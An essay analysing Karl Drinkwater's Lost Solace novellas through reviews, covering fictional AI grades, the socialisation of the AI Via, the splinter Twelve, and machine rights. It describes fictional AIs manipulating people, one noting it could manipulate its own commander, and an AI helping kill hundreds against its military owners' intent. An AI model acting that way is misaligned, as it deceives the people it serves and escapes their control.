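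Two phrases in reviews may have encouraged the mistake. Eclectic Review's *Ruabon (Lost Tale of Solace #4) by Karl Drinkwater* (2021), a review of a later novella, calls Athene a "rogue AI", but a rogue AI is one that has escaped control, and it may have been lawful before that. karlou's review of *Helene* mentions "Aseides' Law of Nuvo-Emergent AI Development", which sounds like legislation. But it sets out the stages through which a new artificial mind develops, so it is presumably a scientific law, like Newton's.

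### Level six and level seven

The UFS grades its AIs by number, and *Grubane* (2020) gives the clearest picture of the scale. Major Grubane commands the *Aurikaa*, the UFS's most feared cruiser. According to Hair Past A Freckle (2020), karlou's book blog, the ship's mind is a conglomerate of a hundred level six AIs called splinters, while AIs of levels two to five do back-up work. Level six AIs are new, and since the story takes place just before *Lost Solace*, they were probably the best the UFS had in regular service when Opal stole her ship.

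If Folk-Williams's "level seven" belongs to the same scale, Clarissa is a step above the minds that run the fleet's most feared cruiser, which fits Drinkwater's description of ViraUHX as the most advanced AI in the universe. No reviewer gives an official definition of level seven. One blurb for *Helene* calls ViraUHX "a goddess-level AI". The phrase suits a machine that later takes the name Athene, but it sounds more like advertising than a grade.

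The grades are a poor guide to which machines have feelings. Grubane's personal splinter, Aurikaa12, or Twelve, is supposedly incapable of feeling anything. Stephanie Jane, in *Adds interesting depth to the main series*, notes that Twelve narrates the novella and that Grubane is gradually coaching it at chess, which leads them into philosophy. Twelve comes to envy some human abilities. The other splinters think it is slightly corrupted, and it finds them too functional. All hundred splinters have the same grade, so an official who looked only at the grade would miss the change in Twelve, which apparently came from spending its time with one person who talked to it.

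Grubane's orders are to kill a million inhabitants of a planet and make sure the rest comply. The blurb raises the question of whether orders can be reinterpreted, and Grubane is wondering the same thing while Twelve learns strategy from him. The reviewer at Hair Past A Freckle was never quite sure who was bluffing. Twelve also notices that its lack of a gender makes humans uncomfortable, and that it could use their discomfort to manipulate them. A commander might welcome this insight when the ship negotiates with enemies, but worry that the ship could manipulate him too.

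Grubane also appears in *Lost Solace*, where he encounters Opal and Clarissa, so he is presumably the major who speaks to Opal by video. If so, the officer sent to recover the stolen AI already knew that such machines can grow beyond their specifications, and he hunted this one anyway. Opal's fight with the warship is also worse if Grubane was still commanding the *Aurikaa*, because Twelve was then aboard the ship she was trying to destroy.

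### Helene and the education of ViraUHX

Drinkwater's novella *Helene* is dated 3 October 2019 on Apple Books and listed at 17,234 words on Gumroad. It is set in a single location and told mostly through conversation. Dr Helene Vermalle, a civilian expert in "Emergent AI Socialisation", comes to a restricted military zone to help ViraUHX, or Via, through four theoretical stages of development. The blurb and the reviews do not name the stages, but the reviewers describe something like a very fast childhood.

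Via is intensely curious. Bookboons (2024) describes it trying to understand Vermalle, its creators, its own capacities and the world outside. Protocol limits what Vermalle may tell it. Via wants to trust her, but she is wary of it. She soon realises that it is developing much faster than anyone expected and that it could be manipulating her.

Via also keeps trying to tell jokes, many of which fall flat. Eclectic Review's *Helene (Lost Tales of Solace #1) by Karl Drinkwater* describes Via as learning to manipulate people and to tell jokes at the same time. Both skills depend on predicting what a listener expects, so Vermalle could hardly have taught Via one without giving it some talent for the other.

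At one point Via throws a tantrum over physical restrictions it considers unfair. To karlou, this resembles a teenager raging at its parents' hypocrisy, except that Via could easily kill Vermalle. The comparison also makes Via's complaint easier to take seriously. Parents restrain children partly for the children's own good and expect to stop, but nothing in the reviews suggests that the UFS ever meant to let Via go.

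karlou considers the conversation about Vermalle's home planet, Indostaqor Beta, one of the best. The UFS conquered the planet, and people now call its inhabitants lazy and promiscuous. Vermalle tells Via that if enough people believe something for long enough, it can become true, and she has worked hard to escape what people expected of her. The point applies just as well to Via, because an AI that everyone around it treats as a weapon may well become one.

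Then Gillesto Lainy, the Sector Primogenitur (a high regional official), visits. Clegg calls him a pantomime villain and compares him to the Harkonnens, the cruel ruling family in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. Lock and Load Brides of Christ's review of *Helene* mentions a despotic ruler and brutish guards, presumably Lainy and his escort. According to Eclectic Review, his visit threatens everything the pair have learned, but reviewers don't say what he does.

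The reviewers also keep the ending secret, though it plainly upset them. Clegg mentions a shock near the end. Bookboons was "still mourning" afterwards and thought Via's failed jokes made the ending sadder. This sounds like a death, most likely Vermalle's, since Via survives to be stolen. But the two could also have been separated, or Via could have lost its memory of her. The last scenes bring in what karlou calls a familiar face from *Lost Solace*, almost certainly Opal's, because Elaine, a reviewer on Goodreads, finished *Helene* wanting to know what happened next to "Opal and Via". Clegg felt that Drinkwater still left too large a gap before the first novel. If Vermalle dies, the AI that Opal steals has recently lost the first person who was kind to it.

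### A weapon with a conscience

The blurb for *Helene* describes the conflict in two sentences: "They want a weapon. She wants to instil an overriding sense of morality." It does not explain why a weapon needs a specialist in socialisation, but the reason is fairly easy to guess. A warship fighting alone in deep space has to anticipate its enemies and understand what its commanders meant as well as what they said, so it needs to form beliefs about what people want and why. It can then also form beliefs about its commanders' motives, and may come to disapprove of them.

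The UFS could reply that it wants an AI to choose its own tactics but not its own goals. Real armies expect an officer to decide how best to take a hill, but not to reconsider the war. This is a coherent demand, and Twelve's siblings seem to meet it.

But it is incompatible with what Vermalle wants, because of the word "overriding". A conscience that gives way whenever an officer issues an order does not override anything. Most of the time the difference would not show, since a moral AI and an obedient one would both defend a convoy against pirates. But if somebody like Grubane received an order to kill a million people, Vermalle's AI would have to refuse, while the military's would have to obey.

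Vermalle can't say this openly because she has to prove her loyalty to the government while she works. The blurb mentions the risk of her "being categorised as disloyal", and karlou points out that she is as much under her superiors' control as Via is. The UFS sorts its people much as it sorts its machines. It doesn't trust Vermalle, who comes from a conquered planet, but it asks her to make sure its most powerful weapon can be trusted.

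It is hard to tell whether Vermalle succeeded in teaching the AI morality. It later helps Opal kill hundreds of people, which the military did not intend. Perhaps Opal's hack cut it off from some of what it had learned, or perhaps Via took the lessons seriously and concluded that the UFS deserved to be fought.

A less independent mind would have been safer for the UFS but also less useful, as *Hidden Solace* shows. In Opal's prison, an ever-present AI called Dulcetta governs her daily routine. According to SciFi Mind, each escape attempt teaches Opal more about Dulcetta's limitations, and she uses this knowledge in the next one. Dulcetta apparently gives the UFS no trouble, but a determined prisoner can work out what it will miss.

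The man who runs that prison and tortures Opal is called Aseides, the same name as in Aseides' Law. Drinkwater probably repeated the name deliberately. If they are the same man, the UFS's authority on how artificial minds grow up is also its torturer, and he wants to find the mind that got away. His standing in the UFS depends on finding it. His attempt to remake Opal's beliefs would then also suggest how he might have raised Via if the job had been his alone. Vermalle also wanted to shape Via's values, but tried to do it by persuasion and left Via room to disagree.

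### Ruabon's secret friends

*Ruabon*, published on 1 July 2021 (Jenna, 2021), moves the same conflict from a secret project to a dull shift at work. Ruabon Nadarl is a senior cadet from Tecant, a mining planet that the UFS claims to have "liberated". He sits in a control room on a space station and scans for unauthorised ships. To pass the time, he secretly builds personalities into the robots he operates.

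Hair Past Freckle's *Ruabon (Lost Tales of Solace) by Karl Drinkwater* (2021) gives the fullest account of Ruabon's world, Tecant. The planet matters to the UFS mainly as a link in the Cordon, an invisible surveillance web around UFS space. The station's official purpose is to protect miners from pirates, but people believe it is also meant to stop Tecant from leaving. Ruabon had welcomed the UFS, but it has since cut jobs and begun taking the planet's resources instead of buying them, and criticising it in public is unwise. Workers who miss their targets can receive the message "You have Been Terminated for Inefficiency", which the reviewer finds ominous.

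Stephanie Jane, in *An exciting story*, adds that the native people can choose only between the mines and low-skilled military work. So when Ruabon detects an intruder on the communications tower, he sees his one chance to become somebody and sends his robots after the intruder instead of leaving it to the commandos.

The blurb for *Ruabon*, reprinted in Lock and Load Brides of Christ's review, says that the protagonist could "break UFS laws and try to capture the intruder himself". It mentions no other lawbreaking in his story and does not say that giving robots personalities is illegal. Stephanie Jane calls the personalities a "clandestine side project" that he risks exposing, so he evidently expects trouble if his superiors find out, but he could expect that for wasting company time. The blurb adds that the UFS cares only about the outcome, so if he succeeds he will be a hero and nobody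 will mind that he broke the law.

The intruder turns out to be Opal, with Athene waiting in the ship. The story takes place during *Chasing Solace* but for once follows a likeable character on the other side. He exceeds his authority, and the ship gets away. His team admires him, though his prospects look poor.

Ruabon's robots are flirtatious and cheerful, and the reader gets to know them through their private messages. Hair Past A Freckle calls them the closest thing Ruabon has to friends and says that Drinkwater sharply reminds the reader that they are still "disposable tools". A scene near the end shows that Ruabon, at least, has some awareness of their sentience. Their sentience is more open to doubt than Via's, because he wrote their personalities for his own amusement, and a robot programmed to flirt may feel nothing. But if he is right, a bored cadet on shift has done roughly what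 the military needed a leading expert and a secret base to do. To control which machines have minds, the state would then have to monitor every control room, and it seems to watch mainly for ships and disloyalty.

Ruabon also sends his friends into danger to improve his own position. The UFS treats him as replaceable, and he treats the robots the same way, although he likes them.

### Owning minds and forbidding them

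The UFS makes sentient machines on purpose and treats them as equipment, although the phrase "illegally sentient AI" suggests a law against creating them. Such a law would restrain the builders and could prevent a good deal of suffering, because the minds that might suffer would never exist. The UFS behaves as if its law instead denied rights to machine minds, which would let a government build and own as many as it liked.

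Real lawyers have also discussed a third possibility, giving AI some legal standing. *The Rights of Sentient Machines*, from the British Society for Computers and Law, describes a debate involving the UK Supreme Court and the Law Commission of England and Wales about when AI should receive a legal personality similar to a company's. The debate grew out of disputes over liability, for example when a driverless car or an AI giving medical advice does harm. This kind of legal personality is mainly a way to hold somebody accountable. It would do little for Clarissa, because a court could hold the AI responsible for the people it helped Opal kill and the navy could still wipe its memory.
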